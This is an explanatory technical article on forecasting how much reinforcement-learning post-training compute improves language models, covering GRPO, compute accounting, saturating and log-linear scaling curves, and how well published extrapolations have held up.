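# Forecasting capability gains from reinforcement-learning compute

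## What is reinforcement-learning post-training, and why forecast its gains?

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a late stage in training a large language model. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics and programming. AI developers have put rapidly growing amounts of computation into it since late 2024. Forecasting its gains means predicting, from a small run or the first part of a long one, how well a model will perform after more training. With reliable forecasts, developers and regulators would know in advance when a model will reach an ability that calls for safeguards.

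A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. Its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, store what it has learned. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books.

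All training after that point is post-training. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a curated set of good answers, still by predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model no answers to imitate, only a score for the answers it produces. In many earlier systems, the score came from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Studies that try to forecast RL mostly use a verifiable reward instead, which is a score from an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or the program passes its tests. The tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring rule together make up an environment. An environment for school mathematics is little more than a list of problems with an answer key, while one for software work includes a computer for the model to use.

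### One step of training

Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base using RL alone, without supervised fine-tuning first. Their paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a single mathematics problem through it.

Suppose the correct answer is 12. The model writes 16 solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program reads the final answer from each solution and checks whether it is 12. If four are right, they each earn a reward of 1 and the other twelve earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. (R1-Zero also earned reward for laying out its answer in the required format.) Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then calculates an "advantage" for each solution by subtracting the group average from its reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43. The four correct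 solutions get +1.73 each and the twelve wrong ones get −0.58 each. GRPO changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. One safeguard limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update, and another penalises drift away from a recent copy of the model.

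The check covers only the result, so training reinforces a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation and discourages good reasoning that ends in an arithmetic slip. If all 16 solutions are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Each training step for R1-Zero covered 32 problems and 512 solutions, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer. Both accuracy and length jumped after step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Someone extending the earlier curve by eye would not have predicted that jump. Maximum length is part of the recipe, the full set of choices in an RL run, which also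 includes the loss function, batch size, numerical precision and selection of tasks.

### Counting the compute

RL compute is the computation used in an RL run. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, write it as the sum of the compute for generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Scoring takes almost no compute when a simple program does it, but a lot when a second large model does. Generation tends to take most of the hardware. In a typical run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), 64 of the 80 chips only generated attempts, and the other 16 trained the model.

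Researchers report total compute in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour), arithmetic operations (FLOP) or training steps, and converting between these units is not straightforward. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts about six operations per parameter for each token in ordinary training and about two for each token generated. Generation uses the chips less fully, so it takes more GPU-hours than its operation count would suggest.

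R1-Zero shows how much the unit matters. Its training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or some 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Khatri and colleagues give this as 100,000 GPU-hours and 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. In May 2025, the research group Epoch AI relayed a far higher estimate, based on a guess of two trillion generated tokens, that put the RL of DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's more polished successor, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 20% of pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own figures. R1-Zero and R1 together took 142,000 GPU-hours, which would yield only 5 × 10²³ FLOP even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed throughout. In a 2026 cost model, Epoch AI assumes that RL reaches 5% to 20% of full speed, which would put the two runs together at between 1% and 3% of pretraining.

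Even an exact compute total omits how the compute was divided. Wilhelm and Kao varied this division while holding the budget roughly fixed, using a three-billion-parameter model. With rule-based scoring, the run with the highest training reward used about 72% of its compute to update the model. When a second model graded the intermediate steps, the figure was about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. These were small experiments on one family of models, but they are a reason for caution when comparing two papers that plot their results against "compute".

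Inference compute, which a trained model uses to answer questions, is separate from RL compute. The two are easy to confuse because RL generates its attempts in the same way that a finished model generates its answers, and because a model that has learned to write longer solutions uses more inference compute each time it runs. Part of R1-Zero's gain came with such an increase in inference compute. The two can also substitute for each other. Epoch AI judges that when a model can already solve a task with more inference compute, using it is frequently more efficient than adding RL, but that RL can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of inference compute had solved.

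### Scoring the result

The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. Because a single attempt is a noisy sample, DeepSeek drew 64 answers to each AIME problem and averaged their scores. Pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, can be far higher. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. RL can therefore greatly raise pass@1 on problems the model could already solve occasionally.

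The choice of test tasks also affects what a score shows. Khatri and colleagues randomly set aside 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems in their training collection and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. Because the model never trained on this held-out validation set, its score shows whether it learned more than the answers it practised. But the problems come from the same source as the training tasks, so a good score is weaker evidence of ability on other kinds of work. AIME, which has its own authors and style, is a somewhat harder test of that.

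### The precedent of pretraining

Researchers hope to forecast gains from RL because forecasting has worked for pretraining. A scaling curve is a fitted formula that gives performance as a function of compute. For pretraining, performance is measured by the loss, which is roughly how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.054, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 12%, wherever on the curve one starts. The literature survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies that fit a pure power law find an exponent of about 0.05.

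Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and amount of text. With N parameters and D training tokens, their formula for the loss is

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size and the third the penalty for finite training; a, b, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to data. They trained over 400 models, the largest with some 16 billion parameters, and concluded that developers were building models too large and training them too briefly. To test this they trained Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as an existing model of 280 billion. Chinchilla beat it on a large range of tests.

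OpenAI went further in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The extrapolation factor is the compute at which a prediction is tested divided by the largest compute used in the fit, so here it was at least 10,000. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, with a factor of at least 1,000, and registered those predictions before training ended. They were close for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Success rates close to zero are nearly impossible to extrapolate, which makes it hard to forecast an ability that has yet to appear. OpenAI wrote that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety.

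RL curves differ from this precedent because they plot a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so they must eventually flatten. The score that a fitted curve approaches as compute grows without limit is called its ceiling. Over a limited range, the curve may still look log-linear, rising by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Epoch AI saw roughly that pattern in published plots from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The early points alone may not show where such a curve will flatten. A plateau may mean that the model has stopped improving, or that the test has no problems left that the model can still learn to solve. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *How to scale RL* (2025) that RL curves are for now mainly a tool for comparing training methods on a given base model, and are far from the more fundamental regularity found in pretraining.

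The training data also differ, because pretraining uses text that exists before the run begins, while in RL the model learns from its own attempts, so every update changes the data for the next one. Problems that the model always or never solves give no training signal. The useful problems are those it solves sometimes, and these change as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Training can therefore run out of useful problems before it runs out of compute, and its early progress depends on what the pretrained model can already do occasionally.

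### The problem of early warning

Safety testers measure a model as it is, but the model can change without a new pretraining run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving finished models, from teaching them to use a web browser to fine-tuning on better data. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and most of the techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in that compute would have. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME, from training that used a few per cent of its pretraining compute, is a later example. A test that finds no dangerous ability today may be out of date after a few weeks of further training. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures take effect at a lower level of ability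 than the one believed to be dangerous. The width of the buffer depends on how much ability further training could add, which forecasts would estimate. Early warning here means evidence that a model will reach a specified dangerous ability, obtained early enough to prepare safeguards.

### Three kinds of forecast

Discussions of RL forecasting often fail to distinguish between predictions of very different difficulty. The easiest is predicting the rest of a single run, where the model, tasks and recipe stay the same and only the compute grows. Khatri and colleagues did this when they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, an extrapolation factor of 2. Such a forecast can save money by revealing a poor recipe early, but it leaves little time to prepare. A forecast made halfway through R1-Zero's training would have come about four days before the end.

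A developer may instead want to use small pilot runs to predict a larger run with the same recipe. DeepSeek did this informally when it tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model and, because the results were promising, went ahead with one more than twenty times as large. But the curves of Khatri and colleagues hold for a fixed model and fixed training data. When they applied their recipe to a much larger model, it needed only a sixth of the RL compute to outperform the smaller one, and its ceiling was much higher. The small model's curve alone would not have predicted either result.

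Gains in the next generation of models are even harder to forecast, because the pretrained model, the recipe, the tasks and the environments may all change at once. Lambert pointed out that the work of Khatri and colleagues doesn't cover how different data affects results or how to choose the base model. Forecasts for future generations have so far relied on trends in compute. In May 2025 Epoch AI observed that OpenAI's o3 had used ten times the training compute of its predecessor o1, released four months earlier. It reasoned that growth at that pace would bring RL up to the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year, after which growth would slow to about fourfold a year. Turning this compute forecast into a forecast of ability requires two assumptions that Epoch AI was unsure of: that developers will find enough suitable problems, and that compute, rather than better data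 or algorithms, produced most of the earlier gains.

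## What shape do the scaling curves have?

Most studies of RL compute fit either an S-shaped curve, which flattens towards a ceiling, or a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling. Over a short stretch of training the log-linear curve approximates the S-curve, so both can fit the same data about equally well, but their long-range forecasts are very different.

### The saturating curve

Khatri and colleagues model the pass rate on held-out problems, after an amount of compute C, as

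R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score before RL and A is the ceiling, so A − R0 is the most improvement that RL can bring. The rest of the formula gives the share of that improvement the model has made so far. The share is one half when C equals Cmid. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Going from 10% to 90% of the improvement takes 81 times the compute if B is 1, and 9 times if B is 2.

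For the standard recipe on an eight-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.610, a B of 1.92 and a Cmid of about 2,500 GPU-hours. The 100,000-GPU-hour run used the same model with larger batches, and its curve had a ceiling of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and a Cmid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. The larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed learning, so the standard recipe would still have looked better after a few thousand GPU-hours.

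Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit A, B and Cmid all at once, so they tried every ceiling A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of Cmid. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. When they repeated one training run three times, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences in ceiling under 0.02 as noise.

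They also exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit. In most of their runs this is about one pass through the training problems, during which the score rises quickly and almost in a straight line before settling into the S-curve. Less stable recipes tended to stall early or stray from the curve. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, chosen because a later one left too few points and an earlier one added noise. For the 100,000-hour run, fits starting at zero and at 1,500 hours gave the same ceiling. But many of the experiments comparing recipes lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so the cut-off discards about 40% of each run. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which fits the same curve but measures compute by the number of generated attempts, also found that the earliest points can disproportionately affect the fit.

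### Why not a power law?

Pretraining studies usually fit power laws. For a pass rate, the equivalent would be

R(C) = A − D/C^B

where D is a constant, and the gap to the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion each time compute doubles. At very low compute this formula gives scores far below zero, so researchers can use it only above some threshold and must throw away the data below it. RL runs have few points to spare. The main fit for the 100,000-hour run rested on about 75 evaluations.

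The power-law fit was also unstable. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, when fitted to that run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 hours. The saturating curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to late data alone, such as from 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

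It works there because the two formulas converge at high compute. Once C is far above Cmid, the term (Cmid/C)^B is small, and 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. The saturating curve then becomes

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R0) · Cmid^B / C^B

which is a power law with D equal to (A − R0) · Cmid^B. The saturating curve's advantage is that it also describes the earlier part of a run, so it can use more of the data.

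This is a practical argument for an S-shape, and other S-shaped formulas might work just as well. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared several of them on a different kind of learning curve, the average score of AI agents on 134 tasks over 12 hours. More than one S-shaped formula fit the data, but a straight line in log time did not. The choice of formula matters for forecasting because two S-curves can agree closely in the middle and still approach their ceilings differently.

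All these curves only rise, so they cannot describe a run in which performance falls. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted S-curves to most of its RL runs but could not fit some unstable ones. For those, it used the best score observed before any collapse as the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Even when a curve fits the early part of a run well, its forecast therefore depends on training staying stable.

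### The log-linear approximation

The log-linear form is simpler:

R(C) = Rref + b · log10(C/Cref)

Here Rref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this formula for small models that they pretrained on records of chess games and then trained with RL on chess puzzles. They could not fit the full saturating curve reliably because most of their runs ended well before the scores flattened.

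They derived the line from the curve with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a smooth curve near a chosen point by its tangent there. The only thing to work out is the slope of the saturating curve against log10 C, which is

b = B · ln(10) · (R − R0) · (A − R) / (A − R0)

The slope depends on the product of the improvement already made, R − R0, and the improvement still to come, A − R. It is small at the start of training and near the ceiling, and largest halfway between R0 and A, where it equals B · ln(10) · (A − R0)/4. The tangent is also most accurate there, because the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards.

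So b is not a fixed property of a model. The slope can be low, then high, then low again over a single run. Shen and colleagues saw this on their easiest puzzles, where the best-pretrained models had low slopes because they were already close to their maximum. They warn against taking a good log-linear fit as evidence that the gains are unlimited.

A pass rate cannot rise in a straight line forever, but some other measures can. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, to play two computer games. The average game score did not extrapolate well. They then computed Elo ratings, which are used in chess to infer strength from wins and losses. Every pair of agents played identical game instances, and the higher scorer counted as the winner. The ratings rose log-linearly with compute, by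 241 points per tenfold increase in one game and 224 in the other.

The two shapes can describe the same progress. An Elo difference measures the odds of winning, so if an agent's rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, its chance of beating a fixed opponent follows the saturating curve exactly, with R0 = 0 and A = 1. The win rate flattens because the opponent has become too easy to beat, even though the agent's rating is still rising.

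### A theory of the curves

Khatri and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted the data, and the log-linear form has the same justification. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why RL might produce such curves.

They treat answering a problem as two stages. The model picks a strategy, such as algebraic simplification or a search through all cases, and then carries it out. Only some strategies are valid for a given problem. The expected score is the probability p of picking a valid strategy, multiplied by the probability of then reaching the right answer. Cheng and colleagues consider a phase of training in which the model no longer improves at carrying strategies out, so that all further progress comes from picking valid ones more often. With almost no penalty for drifting from the starting model, p then grows at a rate proportional to

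[p(1 − p)]²

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the training signal, which vanishes if all attempts use a valid strategy or if none do. The other comes from how the model converts internal scores into probabilities, since a given change in the scores barely moves a probability near 0 or 1. Progress is therefore slow while valid strategies are rare, fastest when p is one half, and slow again once they dominate.

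Neither formula solves this growth equation exactly. Cheng and colleagues prove that both approximate the solution over a limited range of p, with an error bound that shrinks with the square of that range. They put the error below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points, but in an example in their appendix, where p rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the bound is 4.9% for the saturating curve and 1.75% for the line.

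The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- Training uses a single problem, moves in infinitely small steps and has an almost negligible drift penalty. Elapsed training time stands in for compute.
- The model's internal representation of problems stays fixed and is rich enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. With more than one training problem, the wider theory also assumes, for simplicity, that their representations do not overlap, though it extends to cases where no representation is a weighted sum of the others.
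- After some point, the model's skill at carrying out strategies is constant. All valid strategies are equally probable and equally successful, and all invalid ones are equally probable.
- On the test problems, training changes which strategy the model picks but not how well it carries the strategy out, and the change improves the score.

Real runs use thousands of problems and update every part of the model, so they violate several of these conditions. Cheng and colleagues found evidence that the choice of strategy shifts. They used a language model to classify the approaches in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after RL on mathematics problems. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which is consistent with training concentrating probability on a few of them. But 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear among the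 16 earlier answers to the same question. Sixteen samples are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or had been rare before training. The comparison also doesn't measure how fast the shift happens, which determines the shape of the curve.

The theory gives some reason to trust either formula for short forecasts, but much less reason to trust the fitted ceiling, A. Cheng and colleagues note that even under all these assumptions, A need not equal the score that training would eventually reach.

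### Why early data cannot settle the ceiling

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a model's true curve has R0 = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours. The model scores 0.333 after 2,000 GPU-hours and 0.467 after 8,000. A log-linear fit through those two points rises by 0.067 with each doubling of compute.

Another saturating curve starts from the same score and passes through both points. It has a ceiling of 0.80, a B of about 0.74 and a Cmid of about 10,800 GPU-hours. The table compares the three curves. All the numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

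| RL compute (GPU-hours) | True curve, A = 0.60 | Alternative curve, A = 0.80 | Log-linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4,000 | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.400 |
| 8,000 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 16,000 | 0.520 | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| 128,000 | 0.588 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| 2,048,000 | 0.599 | 0.788 | 1.000 |

Between 1,500 and 8,000 GPU-hours, the two saturating curves never differ by more than about 0.6 percentage points. On a test with 30 problems and 32 attempts at each, the random error in a single measurement can be more than twice that. At 16,000 hours, double the compute, the three forecasts still differ by only about two points. At 128,000 hours, the gap between the lowest and the highest is almost 15 points. Just beyond two million hours, the line's forecast exceeds a perfect score.

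If the level of concern were a score of 0.70, the forecast would depend on the choice of curve. The model with a ceiling of 0.60 never reaches that score, while the alternative curve reaches it at about 94,000 GPU-hours and the log-linear fit at about 91,000. Someone with data up to 8,000 GPU-hours could not tell whether the threshold was unreachable or could be reached with about twelve times the current compute.

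The algebra explains why. When C is far below Cmid, the saturating curve is approximately

R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0) · (C/Cmid)^B

In this expression the ceiling appears only in the combination (A − R0)/Cmid^B. Doubling both the total improvement, A − R0, and Cmid^B leaves the early curve unchanged, so no amount of early data can distinguish a low ceiling reached soon from a high one reached later. Near the midpoint, the ceiling and the steepness trade off in a similar way, because the slope there depends on the product B(A − R0). Only data from the bend towards the plateau can resolve these ambiguities.

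Fits to real runs show the same problem. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks, including the 2024 AIME. Over the 200 training steps used for fitting, the saturating curve accounted for 98.1% of the variation in AIME scores and the straight line for 98.2%. On two benchmarks, the best saturating fit had a ceiling of 1.000, the highest value they allowed. For one of these, the programming test LiveCodeBench, the fit put the halfway point beyond a million GPU-hours. The model scored only 35.3% on that test after training, so the perfect ceiling reflects a lack of information in the data.

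Their second run, on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems, shows that even a plausible fitted ceiling can depend heavily on the unit of compute. On LiveCodeBench, the ceiling was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model was scoring 36.7% at that point, so it had almost 12 points left to gain by the first fit and just over 1 by the second.

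Shen and colleagues also found the ceiling hard to determine in their chess experiments. They estimated it only for models with 20 million parameters, the smallest they trained with RL, because no other runs came close enough to a plateau. They judged that larger models would have needed about ten times as much RL compute per run to get that close.

Successful ceiling estimates come from runs that have already begun to flatten. According to the fitted curve, Khatri and colleagues' largest run had made about 93% of its total improvement by 50,000 GPU-hours, where the data for the fit ended. Their stability checks on that run varied the start of the fitting window and once extended its end to the full 100,000 hours. They never moved the end earlier, so they did not test whether a much shorter run would have given the same ceiling. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* did remove the last 30%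 of the data, which lowered the fitted ceiling by just 1.6%, but this corresponds to an extrapolation factor of only about 1.4.

The straight-line and plateau formulas were almost impossible to tell apart on the data used for fitting. When Cheng and colleagues later extended both of their runs to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on the mixture bent towards a plateau.

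## How well have extrapolated curves held up?

Researchers test a scaling curve by fitting it to the early part of a run, letting the run continue and comparing the new scores with the forecast. Most of the tests in the table below come from work already described, but *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adds forecasts for language models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

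| Study | Model | Training tasks | Fitted up to | Run to | Extrapolation factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, large batches | Mathematics | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 | Scores close to the curve |
| Khatri and colleagues | Scout | Mathematics | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 | Scores close to the curve |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, three repeats and several variants | Mathematics | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 2 | Scores close to the curves |
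| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Mathematics and programming | Half the planned compute | All of it | 2 | Scores close to both curves |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | Mathematics | Step 200 | Step 350 | Almost 2 | Straight line closer |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | Mathematics and programming | Step 200 | Step 350 | Almost 2 | Saturating curve closer |
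| *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* | Mainly 7 billion parameters | Mathematics | First 71% of test scores, on average | End of run | About 1.4 | Typical error 0.86 points |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Mathematics | Early steps | End of run | – | R² above 0.99 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Small game-playing networks | Starpilot | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 and 100 | Elo forecast 41 and 80 points too high |
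| Zheng and colleagues | Small game-playing networks | Craftax | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 and 100 | Elo forecast 45 points too low, then 81 too high |

The forecasts for language models mostly held up, but they extrapolated by a factor of two or three at most, whereas the forecast of GPT-4's pretraining loss extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000.

### The largest runs

Khatri and colleagues ran the longest tests. They trained a model with eight billion parameters for 7,400 steps and Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, for 7,100. Scout has a mixture-of-experts design, so each token passes through only part of the network. In both runs, the later scores stayed close to the extended curve. They show this in plots and give no numerical error, but for the smaller model, fitting the curve to the whole run instead of the first half raised the estimated ceiling only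 from 0.645 to 0.655.

That shift is within the noise margin of 0.02. But three runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the 100,000 GPU-hour run used larger batches and was done only once.

These tests were also easier than their size suggests, because the models had already made most of their progress when the forecast began. In the second half of the smaller model's run, its fitted curve rose only from 93% to 98% of the total improvement. That is a rise of at most about three percentage points in score, even if the model started from zero, so a forecast of no further progress would have missed by no more than that. For Scout, the corresponding rise is at most six points. The tests do show that neither run collapsed or rose above its predicted plateau, which is useful to know before paying for another 50,000 GPU-hours.

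In shorter tests, Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and trained to 16,000, both for the three repeated runs and for variants that each undid one element of the recipe. The later scores again matched the forecasts. But these runs share a model, a set of problems and most of a recipe, so they are closer to repetitions of one test than to independent tests. A run that allowed longer solutions is more informative. The model learned more slowly at first, but the curve fitted to the first half of the run correctly forecast that it would eventually score higher than the standard recipe.

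In their only test that mixed subjects, Khatri and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics and programming together and fitted a separate curve to its held-out score in each. The mathematics curve had a ceiling of 0.595, which is within the noise of the 0.610 from training on mathematics alone. The programming curve had a ceiling of 0.615 and climbed much more gradually, with a steepness B of 1.09, against 2.05 for mathematics. Both forecasts stayed accurate when the researchers extended the run, though they call these results preliminary.

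### Tests by other groups

The two runs that Cheng and colleagues extended show how much the choice of formula can matter. At step 200, where the fitted data ended, the run on mathematics and programming scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME. Under the straight-line fit, doubling the compute would add 6.6 points, whereas the saturating curve had a ceiling of 46.6%. Progress then slowed, and the straight line increasingly overestimated the scores.

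The mathematics-only run had reached 33.1% on the same test. The straight line predicted a gain of another 3.9 points from a doubling, while the saturating curve predicted at most 3.0. This time the result was closer to the straight line. Choosing either formula in advance for both runs would therefore have given the worse forecast for one of them.

Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to scores on public benchmarks, some of them far from the training tasks, whereas Khatri and colleagues had used held-out problems from the training collection. Cheng and colleagues' forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning, a difference they attributed to noise in training. Average scores across benchmarks were also easier to forecast than scores on individual ones, which is a drawback for early warning because it usually concerns one specific ability.

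Tan and colleagues used a different formula. They worked with the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out mathematics problems that the model gets wrong:

log L = −k · log C + E

Here C is compute, k measures how efficiently the model learns and E is a constant for each model. Every doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 50,000 problems and repeated each configuration three times. They predicted the rest of a run from its early steps, and predicted k for the 72-billion-parameter model from estimates of k in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They report an R² above 0.99 for both kinds of forecast. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models equally well.

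R² is the share of the variation in scores that the forecast accounts for. At an R² of 0.99, the typical error is a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores, so its size in percentage points depends on how widely the scores ranged. The formula also doesn't allow scores to level off below a perfect score. Tan and colleagues say the straight-line pattern belongs to the phase of rapid improvement, so their tests cover that phase, while Khatri and colleagues' tests mostly cover the approach to the plateau. Neither group predicted a plateau using only data from the phase of rapid improvement.

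Tan and colleagues found one way a long run can depart from its fitted curve. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the model saw each problem. Up to 25 repetitions did no noticeable harm, but at 100 the model overfitted, meaning it did worse on new problems. A curve fitted to the first few passes through a small collection of problems would not show this decline.

Only *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* reports an average forecast error in percentage points. The researchers fitted the saturating curve to roughly the first 71% of the scores from each run and predicted the rest, with a typical error of 0.86 points. That is small compared with the roughly 25 points that RL could add to a model without supervised fine-tuning. However, the forecasts were short, and the researchers made a good fit more likely by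 removing outliers from the fitting data and letting the split between fitted and predicted scores vary with how quickly each run converged.

### Reinforcement learning in games

Researchers faced the problem of forecasting RL in games before they faced it in language models. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that the usual measure, average total reward per game, may not improve smoothly. Their example is StarPilot, a shooting game in which the agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The game's scoring therefore makes the learning curve uneven.

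They replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in the family needs to reach the same score. If the cheapest way to average 15 points takes 10¹⁵ operations, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, however it was trained. On this scale the curves became regular. Intrinsic performance I depended on the number of parameters N and the number of interactions with the game E approximately as

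I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Ec/E)^αE

where the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula has the same structure as the one Kaplan and colleagues used for language models. It helps a developer decide how to divide a budget between a larger network and longer training.

A curve fitted to intrinsic performance cannot forecast a score that no agent has reached, because intrinsic performance expresses ability in units of compute. By definition, ten times the compute, spent efficiently, gives ten times the intrinsic performance, and converting that into a game score requires agents that have already reached that score. Hilton and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They also warned that learning curves in RL are often very noisy, and they had picked games with relatively little noise.

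The Elo ratings that Zheng and colleagues used in October 2026 do allow such forecasts. The researchers fitted their straight line to the best ratings at budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times the largest of those budgets. They tested two games, StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. At 10 times the compute, one forecast was too high and the other too low, each by about 40 to 45 rating points. At 100 times, both were about 80 points too high. An agent with the predicted rating would have beaten the real agents in about 61% of games, compared with 50% if the forecast had been perfect.

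That is a good result for such a long extrapolation, and it had practical value. The Craftax agent reached 54.0% of the maximum score, against 20.6% for the best previously published agent, though it also trained on far more data. However, progress in Craftax had slowed. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the fitted line rises by 224 points, but networks sized according to Zheng and colleagues' scaling law gained only 123. One interval is not enough to establish that the curve bends, but a straight-line fit could not show a bend even if there were one.

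In Craftax, the best network size also did not grow steadily with compute at small budgets, although scaling studies usually assume it does. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵, so an extrapolation from the first two budgets would have favoured the wrong network at the third. Zheng and colleagues think the game's rules explain this. On their account, agents first learn to fight, then discover that entering the dungeon gives more reward, and stop fighting because the first door is open anyway. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefits from getting more training for the same compute. They conclude that a single scaling law may not hold across all RL environments.

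The networks in these experiments were small and learned from scratch, so the factor of 100 does not apply to language models. An Elo rating is also hard to interpret outside the group of agents it was calculated from, because it predicts which agent would win but does not measure what either can do.

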